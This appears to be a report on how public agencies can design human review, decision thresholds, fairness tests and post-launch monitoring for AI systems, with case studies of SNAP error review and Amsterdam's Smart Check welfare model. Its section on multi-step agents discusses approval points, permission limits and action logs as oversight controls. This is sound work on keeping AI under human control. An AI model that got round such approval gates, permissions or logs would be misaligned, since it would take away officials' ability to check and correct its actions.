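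In Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, a rule that referred every output scoring below 0.99 would have sent 36 percent of questions to a person under the default set-up. The model agreed with the human coders on 83.6 percent of the remaining questions, compared with 69.6 percent of all questions.

Unlike selective prediction, which uses only the machine's confidence, learning to defer also uses the reviewer's record. Developers train a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which either accepts that answer or passes the case to a person. They penalise every wrong final answer equally, whether it came from the machine or the person. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the ideal rejector refers a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's, which is the same as the referral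 rule when the reviewer's time is not counted.

Suppose the machine is 80 percent sure of its answer on two claims, one involving self-employment and the other a foreign pension. Reviewers decide 95 percent of self-employment claims correctly, but only 70 percent of foreign pension claims. A confidence cut-off would treat the two claims alike, whereas a system that has learned to defer would send the self-employment claim to a reviewer and decide the pension claim itself.

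To learn which cases to refer to a reviewer, the system needs many past cases with both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. Agencies often have only the decision. If developers treat that decision as the correct answer, reviewers will appear never to make mistakes, and the system will refer too many cases.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works only if the confidence score corresponds to a real error rate. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), much of the research either assumes the score is useful or concentrates on improving it. In Yorke's experiment, a cut-off of 0.99 would have referred between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of questions, depending on how the researcher set up the model. The lowest figure came when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Almost every output then scored close to 1, including about 370 of the 1,200 that differed from the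 human labels. This may be partly because the software sometimes read the score at a point in the text before the final answer. An agency that made the same change without checking its scores could accidentally eliminate almost all human review.

Language models are unreliable at applying the cut-off themselves. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers told models when to decline a question. GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions at a threshold of only 10 percent. In another experiment, models declined about equally often whatever penalty the researchers announced for a mistake. Results improved when the researchers applied a cut-off afterwards to the models' stated confidence. An agency should therefore apply the cut-off in separate software, and set it by comparing scores with actual error rates on past cases.

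*Confident mistakes* are harder to fix because they never reach a reviewer. Some systems ask a model the same question several times and refer the case if the answers differ. Applied to Yorke's eight set-ups, this method would have referred 291 questions. It would not have referred the 191 on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the coders gave a different one. Those 191 make up just over half of the default set-up's disagreements with the coders.

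The problem can also perpetuate itself, because a system may stop referring cases at some confidence level if the first few answers that reviewers check there happen to be right. Nobody then finds out if the level was unsafe. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address this with an algorithm that uses a deliberately low estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right, which no agency can assume of its reviewers.

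Their algorithm also counts the delay that each referral causes for cases behind it in the queue. Suppose the machine has a 7 percent chance of making a $1,000 mistake, an expected loss of $70. A $40 review by an expert who makes no mistakes is worthwhile if the queue is empty, but not if it also causes $35 of delay. Counting delay reduces the total cost, but it is hard to defend in a public office because two people with identical claims could get different treatment if one applied on a busy day. When the queue is full, the algorithm accepts the machine's answer however doubtful it is. An agency could instead let people wait longer, or keep a fixed cut-off for serious decisions and find more staff.

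Money is also an incomplete measure of harm. A $50 loss that matters little to an agency may leave a family without enough food for a week, and a false accusation of fraud does damage that payment records don't show. Agencies also apply the rule to one case at a time, so they would never refer a $50 mistake for review, even if the same fault affected 10,000 people and cost them $500,000 in total. They need random checks to find such faults. An agency also cannot use the rule to avoid human decisions where the law requires them, as Canada's directive does at its two highest levels.

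Reviewers tire, so their chance of error changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74 percent of normal mammograms in the early morning but 71.70 percent in the late morning. If a benefits reviewer's error rate rose from 1 to 5 percent, the cut-off for a $10,000 mistake would rise from 1.4 to 5.4 percent, and fewer cases would go to the reviewer.

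Two recent methods make this adjustment automatically. Mou and colleagues feed the reviewer's recent successes and failures into the rejector. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer who improves while warming up and then declines as the workload grows. Both methods outperformed ones that assume a constant reviewer, but only in tests on simulated people. Zhang and colleagues' tired reviewer picks a wrong answer at random, whereas a real reviewer who sees a recommendation may simply accept it. An agency may also not learn for months whether a decision was right, which is too late to tell whether someone is tired today. Shortening reviewers' shifts is a simpler way to deal with fatigue.

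### Finding errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) shows why agencies want to target reviews. States run it, and the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. A 2025 law will make states pay a share from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6 percent or more. This rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits. The national rate was 10.62 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

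Many states therefore want an experienced employee to check cases before payment. Checking every case is not feasible, according to the non-profit group Code for America, in *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP*, which advises states to concentrate on the parts of a case where errors are most common. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to choose what to check:

- A risk model ranks cases by their probability of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
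- A language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies.
- Reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

The simulation used data from state audits of a random sample of SNAP households. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on audits from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on audits from 2024. The simulation created flags from the errors auditors had recorded, without having a language model read any case files. It assumed that AI would find 80 percent of the errors visible in the documents, such as a mistyped wage, and none of the errors that weren't, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. It also assumed that 80 percent of flags would be right.

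Reviewers in the simulation took five minutes to check a flag and corrected 80 percent of the real errors. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, without a flag took them ten minutes and gave them a 50 percent chance of correcting any error there. Their time cost the state $30 an hour after a federal contribution.

Of the 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with an error rate of at least 6 percent. The combined method brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for the risk model and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and the risk model succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. AI flags alone worked quickly in California but failed in Massachusetts, where too many errors did not show up in the documents.

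Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour, of which 80 percent are right, corrects about 7.7 errors. A reviewer who searches six parts of cases an hour can correct at most three, even if all six contain errors. Even when Chohlas-Wood assumed that the risk model identified perfectly which cases contained errors, it cost three times as much as the combined method.

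The assumed search time also looks long. The caseworkers in the state's timing exercise checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, while the simulation allows 20. Halving the simulated search time halved the cost ratio to 3.5, and halving the time again would probably bring the ratio below two. But faster searches may find fewer errors, so the real ratio could be higher.

Chohlas-Wood tested many other assumptions, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places. But the study did not separately vary the share of flags that are right. If 25 percent were right, as in the earlier benefit example, a reviewer checking flags would correct only 2.4 errors an hour.

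A simulation cannot show how accurate a real system's flags would be, or whether reviewers would stop looking for other errors once they had dealt with a flag. This simulation also leaves out the cost of building the system and the burden on applicants, who might wait longer or have to send more documents. The payment error rate does not count eligible people whom a state turns away, so a state could meet its target while more families went without help. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with independent assessments of real cases, then running pilots that also measure delays and access to benefits.

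States are adopting AI review tools before such tests are done. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, Blake reports. That is less than $9 a review, which would pay for about 13 minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. The true value could be higher, since an uncorrected error may recur every month, or lower, since some potential errors may not be real. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan has asked what evidence the state has that the tool works, particularly for complicated applications and applicants whose first language is not English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

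### Designing the review

Sending the right cases to reviewers achieves little if the task encourages them to agree with the machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that fraud examiners' habits, such as relying too much on a risk score or looking for familiar patterns, are predictable, so agencies should account for them when designing reviews and test the designs in pilots.

The best-supported choice is to give reviewers independent evidence, as in the default judgment trial and in Allegheny County. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) gives a reason not to show reviewers the machine's conclusion first. In this research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct answers later became wrong, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

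Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer is slow and does not reliably improve decisions. But if the agency records both the first and final judgments, it can see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer, and in which direction. It could get much of that information by using the method on a random share of cases.

Since vigilance may fade with use, Spatola recommends testing whether people still notice failures after long exposure to a system. One way is to plant cases with known mistakes in the ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. With 25 planted cases, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so a small test can reveal a serious problem in a team but cannot fairly rank individuals. The mistakes should resemble real ones, and the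 agency must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. If each independently misses 10 percent of mistakes, together they miss 1 percent. If the second reviewer misses half of the mistakes the first one missed, because both relied on the same misleading record, together they miss 5 percent. Suppose a second review costs $40 and lowers the chance of missing a mistake from 10 to 5 percent. If the machine's output is certainly wrong, the review is worthwhile when the mistake would cost more than $800. If only one output in ten is wrong, the mistake has to cost more than $8,000. Agencies should therefore reserve second reviews for serious decisions. Some states use cheaper checks for food assistance. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes one state's "2-4-Q" ("two minutes for quality") checklist, which reminds caseworkers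 to confirm that they have completed every step.

Caseload limits keep review time from shrinking as work piles up. Zhang and colleagues describe a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. One case does not prove that the workload caused the mistake, but it fits the wider evidence on fatigue. An agency can calculate a limit from the time a proper review takes. At 30 minutes per case, a reviewer with six hours for casework can handle 12 cases a day. The agency also has to decide how to handle cases above the limit, because letting the software approve them without review would defeat the limit's purpose.

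Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the machine without being penalised. Spatola warns that productivity targets can make it rational to accept a machine's output even when overrides are formally allowed. Suppose a reviewer has six hours to complete 60 cases, and accepting an output takes two minutes while overriding it takes 15. The reviewer can override at most 18 and still finish. If three-quarters of the flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, 45 of the 60 need an override, and the target leaves no time for 27 of them. An agency can avoid this by allowing more time for overrides and by judging reviewers on whether their decisions were correct.

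### Agents that take many steps

An agent makes it harder to decide what a person should review. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an application and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it completes the application correctly 82 percent of the time. An official who spent one minute approving each step would need 20 minutes per application, which might be longer than processing it without the agent.

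The referral rule suggests requiring human approval only for steps where a mistake would do serious harm. An agent can search a database or save a draft without approval if someone can easily discard the result. It should need approval before it changes a payment, sends a letter or deletes a record. An agency can reduce the number of approvals by making actions reversible, for example by keeping the old version of a record or delaying a payment change for a day. But reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. Restoring a suspended benefit, for example, does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

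At each approval, the official needs to see the documents and earlier steps that led to the proposed action. Otherwise, they may approve a well-written letter based on the wrong person's file. The software, not the agent, should enforce the approval points, because language models have done poorly at following instructions about when to decline a question.

Limiting an agent's permissions is the strongest part of Rojas's proposal because the limits work even when no one is watching. An agent without access to the payment system cannot change a payment, however badly it reasons. But permissions cannot prevent mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only read files and write summaries may still leave out the fact that would have changed an official's decision.

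Logs of the agent's actions help people find such mistakes only if someone reads them. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies to examine whether public bodies are organised to do this. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility typically approve a project when it starts or changes, after which oversight generally stops. Some officials described their relationship with these units as adversarial, and some had reduced a project's scope before the units saw it.

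This system suits software that changes a few times a year better than an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that the departments using the agent do more of the oversight, with central coordination and some central control. Technical staff would examine logs and test results, while caseworkers would supervise the agent through screens designed with them and worded in the terms they use at work. The study is small, and its participants all came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. It also did not test the proposed arrangement, so it is better evidence of how approval works in these agencies than of how well the proposal would work.

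The officials also said that their colleagues had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. Schmitz and colleagues want people to be able to take over when an agent encounters a paper file or an old system that its monitoring does not cover. Staff can do this only if they have time and still know how to do the work, so an agency that adopts agents because it has lost staff may be the least able to take over from them.

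## Deciding whether results are good enough

Some errors will get through any review process, and someone has to decide whether the system is still worth using. OMB requires US agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but it gives no figure for that level. According to Yorke, the EU leaves many of the choices about measures and acceptance thresholds to providers.

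A single accuracy figure cannot show whether results are good enough for a particular use. The eight set-ups in Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers were about equally accurate, yet 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Even when Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.4 percent of the questions changed label at least once. The five most common topics stayed the same throughout, so any set-up would be adequate for a rough picture of what members of Parliament ask about. If the labels had decided people's benefits, up to a quarter of applicants could have received a different answer because of a technical choice unrelated to their cases.

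Accuracy also counts every error equally. An agency needs to know how often the system makes each kind of error, who suffers from it and whether anyone can undo the damage. The agency also needs to know how often its staff already make the same errors.

### When to act on a probability

Suppose a model estimates a probability *p* that a payment is wrong. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive, here stopping a correct payment, and *M* the cost of a miss, here letting a wrong payment continue. Stopping the payment does harm only if the payment was correct, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Letting it continue has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

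*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the agency should act when the estimated probability of a problem is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. If wrongly stopping a payment is four times worse than missing an overpayment, the agency should stop the payment only when the estimated probability of an overpayment is above 4/5, or 80 percent. A cut-off of 50 percent treats the two errors as equally bad, so a developer who leaves it in place has made that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

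One model can support several actions with different thresholds. Suppose a missed overpayment costs $300. If asking for a document costs an honest claimant $20 in time and trouble, the agency should ask when the probability of an overpayment is above 6 percent. If suspending the payment does $1,200 of harm to an honest claimant, the threshold for suspension is 80 percent. These thresholds apply to whoever decides on the action, including a human reviewer. A separate referral rule determines whether a person looks at the case.

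The formula also shows how bad one kind of error must be, relative to the other, for an existing practice to be justified. About 39 percent of HMRC's travel matches were correct. Suspending child benefit on such a match was therefore justified only if a wrongful suspension was less than about two-thirds as bad as a missed overpayment, a judgement few parents would share.

Like the referral rule, this rule needs probabilities that match real frequencies. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm. It uses the same two costs for everyone, although a suspended payment hurts a family without savings far more than one with savings. *F* should include any harm the agency cannot reverse, such as an eviction.

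### Who decides what an error costs

Analysts can estimate *p* from data, but *F* and *M* depend on whose losses count and how much. The agency loses money on an overpayment, while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful suspension. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore set *F* too low. Choosing *F* and *M* is a political judgment, and the people who make it should be answerable to voters.

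Amsterdam's audit office made a similar point in 2023 when it advised the city's executive to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that it had excluded bias. In its response, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive accepted the advice and promised to change its rules so that high-risk algorithms would need the executive's approval.

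Politicians do not have to agree on an exact ratio. If some councillors think a wrongful suspension is twice as bad as a miss and others think it is six times as bad, their thresholds for suspending a payment are 67 and 86 percent. They would all suspend a payment at 95 percent and continue one at 30 percent, so they only need to argue about cases between 67 and 86 percent.

### How many clean cases are enough

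A test that finds no serious errors is more reassuring the more cases it includes. If the true rate of serious errors is *e*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *e* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Cases tested without a serious error | Claim the test supports |
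|---:|---|
| 30 | Below 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One serious error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Even a limit of 1 percent may be too high, since a programme with a million claimants could have nearly 10,000 serious errors. Where an error could kill someone, a limit of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle, that errors occur independently and that testers notice every error. If testers notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If an error depends on the layout of a pay slip, 30,000 pay slips in 300 layouts may provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases. The limit applies only to the caseload as a whole. If 15 of 300 test cases without errors involve foreign pensions, the system could still be wrong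 in up to 18 percent of such cases.

Finding misses takes a larger sample. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, a random sample needs about 15,000 claims to include 300 wrong ones.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-case test that allows no errors. If a developer tested 14 equally poor versions on separate samples, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. The agency should therefore ask how many versions failed and test the final one on cases the developer has not seen.

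No sample size protects against drift. If a new benefit rule brings in applicants with a kind of income that the test did not include, 30,000 error-free results from last year are almost no evidence that the system will handle their cases correctly. Those results are equally weak evidence if the vendor replaces the model.

### Comparing the system with current practice

An error rate that looks poor may still be lower than the rate staff achieve now. To find out, an agency should compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same cases. Experts first establish the correct answers by relabelling a random sample. Some officials then decide each case with AI and different officials decide it without, so that nobody decides a case they remember.

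The table gives invented results for 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrong. The last two columns add up the errors under two views of how serious they are.

| | Correct claims stopped | Wrong claims missed | Accuracy | Total if a wrongful stop counts as 4 misses | Total if a miss counts as 10 wrongful stops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People alone | 150 | 120 | 97.3% | 720 | 1,350 |
| AI alone | 300 | 40 | 96.6% | 1,240 | 700 |
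| People with AI | 200 | 60 | 97.4% | 860 | 800 |

People working with AI are the most accurate. But people alone do the least harm if wrongful stops matter more than misses, and AI alone does the least harm if misses matter much more than wrongful stops. An agency that tested only the AI could not discover this.

The agency should also count errors separately for each affected group. Wrongful stops could fall from 150 to 120 overall while rising from 10 to 30 among claimants with disabilities. Whether the gain for the others justifies that increase is another political question.

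### Why fairness measures conflict

Comparing groups requires a definition of equal treatment, and the usual definitions can conflict. Suppose the model in the earlier benefit example, which flags 80 percent of wrong claims and 5 percent of correct ones, screens two groups of 10,000 people. Ten percent of claims are wrong in the first group, and 5 percent are wrong in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
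|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong claims flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Correct claims flagged | 450 | 475 |
| Precision | 64% | 46% |

The model has the same error rates in both groups, so in one sense it is fair. But a flag is much more likely to be mistaken in the second group. The agency could raise the cut-off for that group until the flags were equally reliable. The model would then flag fewer of the group's honest claimants but miss more of its wrong claims.

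Better programming cannot remove this conflict. If the base rate of wrong claims differs between two groups, a model that produces any false positives cannot give both groups the same precision, the same share of correct claims flagged and the same share of wrong claims caught all at once. The agency has to choose which kind of equality matters most. It should also check whether the base rates really differ, because wrong or selective labels can make one group's rate look higher than it is.

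### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced all these choices when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. It began in 2019, when Dutch algorithms already had a bad reputation. With the help of an algorithm that profiled parents, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought the government down in 2021. The fullest account of Smart Check is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

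Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

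Developers used 3,400 past investigations to train an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how it reaches a score. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and they avoided postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that one official would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. It also planned training against automation bias.

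The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators had found more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If half the training cases and 7 percent of live ones deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 percent. A 9 percent cut-off makes sense only if a needless investigation is about a tenth as bad as a miss, whereas a 56 percent cut-off would mean that the city considered a needless investigation slightly worse than a miss.

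The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and it considered the use of personal data disproportionate. The developers removed some variables in response, including age, but the city went ahead with the project.

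#### The tests for bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
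| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures and on Dutch applicants by the other. The city chose the third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The drawback is that people who did nothing to warrant an investigation can still be flagged more often in one group than in the other. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, it would have satisfied the city's definition, but it would have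 flagged about 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too. They had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

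To correct the model, developers changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In the city's internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved scrutiny.

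The correction also made the reliability of flags less equal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible, but a better model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in regarding such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in one neighbourhood, and groups that small are hard to test.

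#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. Its earlier bias also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

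The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports published its method and worked from results the city supplied, so the Lighthouse Reports account of the model's performance deserves more weight. Neither had a sound comparison, however, because the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications, but this may refer to the official who checked each flag.

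The city's caution on bias is reasonable because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, about 98 women would be wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The pilot was too small to show either that the model discriminated against women or that it was fair.

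A higher cut-off would probably have reduced the excess flags. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, decided in November 2023 to end the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

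The city could have learned more, without exposing any applicant to the model's mistakes, by letting caseworkers decide as before while the model scored the same applications in the background. Investigators could then have checked the applications on which the model and the caseworkers disagreed, and a random sample of those on which they agreed. This would have shown which did better, although the sample would still have needed to be large enough to compare groups of applicants.

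### What a buyer can find out

Amsterdam built its model and could inspect every part of it, but an agency that buys a system usually starts with what the vendor chooses to disclose. More than 300 public bodies in the United States use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. A coalition of state and local governments wrote the form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

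Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Twenty-two forms received the lowest possible score for describing the training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Vendors did better at explaining what their products were for, and several treated the form as a chance to attract customers. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that they are true.

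Even the numbers vendors gave were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer cannot tell how many cases the vendor tested, whether they resembled the buyer's own, or which errors made up the other 10 percent. None of the reported tests used public data that someone else could check.

A vendor that leaves an answer blank may still have tested its system. The forms are voluntary and often public, and vendors worry about competitors and legal risk. Kuehnert and colleagues found that some vendors and agencies treat the form as the start of a conversation in which the vendor may reveal more. The form is useful for that purpose, but an agency should not approve a purchase based on it. Before signing, the agency can ask for the number of errors of each kind and then run the system on past cases of its own whose answers the vendor has not seen.

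Impact assessments can identify who might suffer and what to test, but they cannot predict the test results. Amsterdam completed assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI, and wrote in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice and chose cases better than staff. The pilot supported neither statement.

Independent reviewers can judge a system only on the evidence they can examine. The bodies that approved Smart Check did so before the pilot, so they could not examine its results. Lighthouse Reports later had much better access, although European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Journalists had to trust officials not to alter the results,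 and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Still, other agencies could use this method to let outsiders test a system without seeing anyone's file.

### Launching an imperfect system

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that stopping it was also a decision, which kept a biased process in place. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI should meet a higher standard than people, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. As of mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

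This is a strong argument when the comparison is sound. If current practice wrongly stops 150 payments in every 10,000 and a new system would wrongly stop 120, without missing more payments that should be stopped, an agency that waits for a perfect system harms 30 more people for every 10,000 claims it handles. Harm from the old process matters as much as harm from the new one, though it rarely causes a scandal. A model is also easier to examine than a caseworker's private judgment, because an agency can run it again on the same cases with one fact changed and adjust it if the result is unfair.

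Critics can accept this and still object to the launch. Smart Check beat caseworkers in internal tests but not on live applications, so an advantage on past data is weak evidence that a system will do better in use. A model's mistake also affects everyone it assesses, whereas one caseworker's prejudice affects one caseload and a colleague may notice it. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. If she is right, the system could discriminate against the first people whose cases it handles before anyone can show that it does.

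Comparing a model with current practice leaves open whether the task is worth doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges officials to ask whether to use AI at all before asking how. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. A fraud model that performs better than caseworkers may still be a worse use of public money than either alternative.

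The case for launching a system is strongest when the agency would have to make the same decisions anyway, the system has done better than the existing process on current cases without affecting their outcomes, and staff can quickly reverse its mistakes. Smart Check met the first condition, but the pilot did not show that it met the second, and no one can undo the distress of a needless home visit. Amsterdam was right not to expand it on that evidence. But the same standard applies to the caseworkers, and the city had better evidence of their bias than most agencies collect.

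## Monitoring a system after launch

A test before launch covers the applicants, rules and software of that time, and any of these can later change. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not do well on its first live cases, but even a system that does can get worse later without any visible malfunction, so an agency has to keep measuring performance.

### What changes after launch

The people who apply for a benefit may change after a system is launched. If a large factory closes, a benefits office may receive many claims that mention redundancy pay, and a model trained on data from years with fewer layoffs will have learned from few such claims. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) gives the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic patterns, which might not have been useful in 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic reduced traffic.

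A new law or policy can change the right answer for people whose circumstances haven't changed. A new form can also change what a recorded number means. If it asks for weekly income where the old form asked for monthly income, new applicants will look much poorer than they are.

People also adapt to a system. GAO points out that objects in photographs are unlikely to change in appearance quickly, whereas people who send fraudulent emails change their tactics to avoid detection. Software that looks for such emails therefore needs more frequent checks than software that recognises objects. Caseworkers adapt too, for example by learning which entry makes a flag disappear. A supplier can also replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name or screens.

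GAO uses the term *data drift* for a statistical difference between incoming data and the training data. An agency can detect data drift by comparing new cases with old ones, without knowing whether any decision was right. A change in how the inputs relate to the true answer, which researchers usually call *concept drift*, is harder to detect. If *x* stands for the recorded facts and *y* for the true answer, data drift changes P(*x*), the mix of cases, while concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an answer given the facts.

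Suppose lawmakers raise the income limit for a benefit from $2,000 to $2,400 a month. The applications and the model's scores look the same as before, but the model now wrongly refuses people with incomes between the two limits. No statistic on the inputs or the scores can reveal this. To detect the error, someone has to know about the new law or work out the correct decision in a set of recent cases.

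| Cause | What changes | Can the agency see it without true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | The mix of inputs | Yes, by comparing new cases with old ones |
| New law or policy | The right answer for the same inputs | Not from the data, but officials know the date |
| Changed data entry | The meaning of a recorded value | Often, as a sudden jump or a rise in blanks |
| People adapting | The inputs, and what they reveal | Only partly |
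| Supplier's update | The output for the same inputs | Yes, by running saved cases again |

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index measures how far the mix of cases has moved. Analysts divide the cases into categories, compare each category's share with its share in a reference period, and add up

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

Suppose the developers tested a model on a group of applicants that was 50 percent employees, 30 percent pensioners and 20 percent self-employed. A year later, the shares are 35, 30 and 35 percent.

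| Applicants | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
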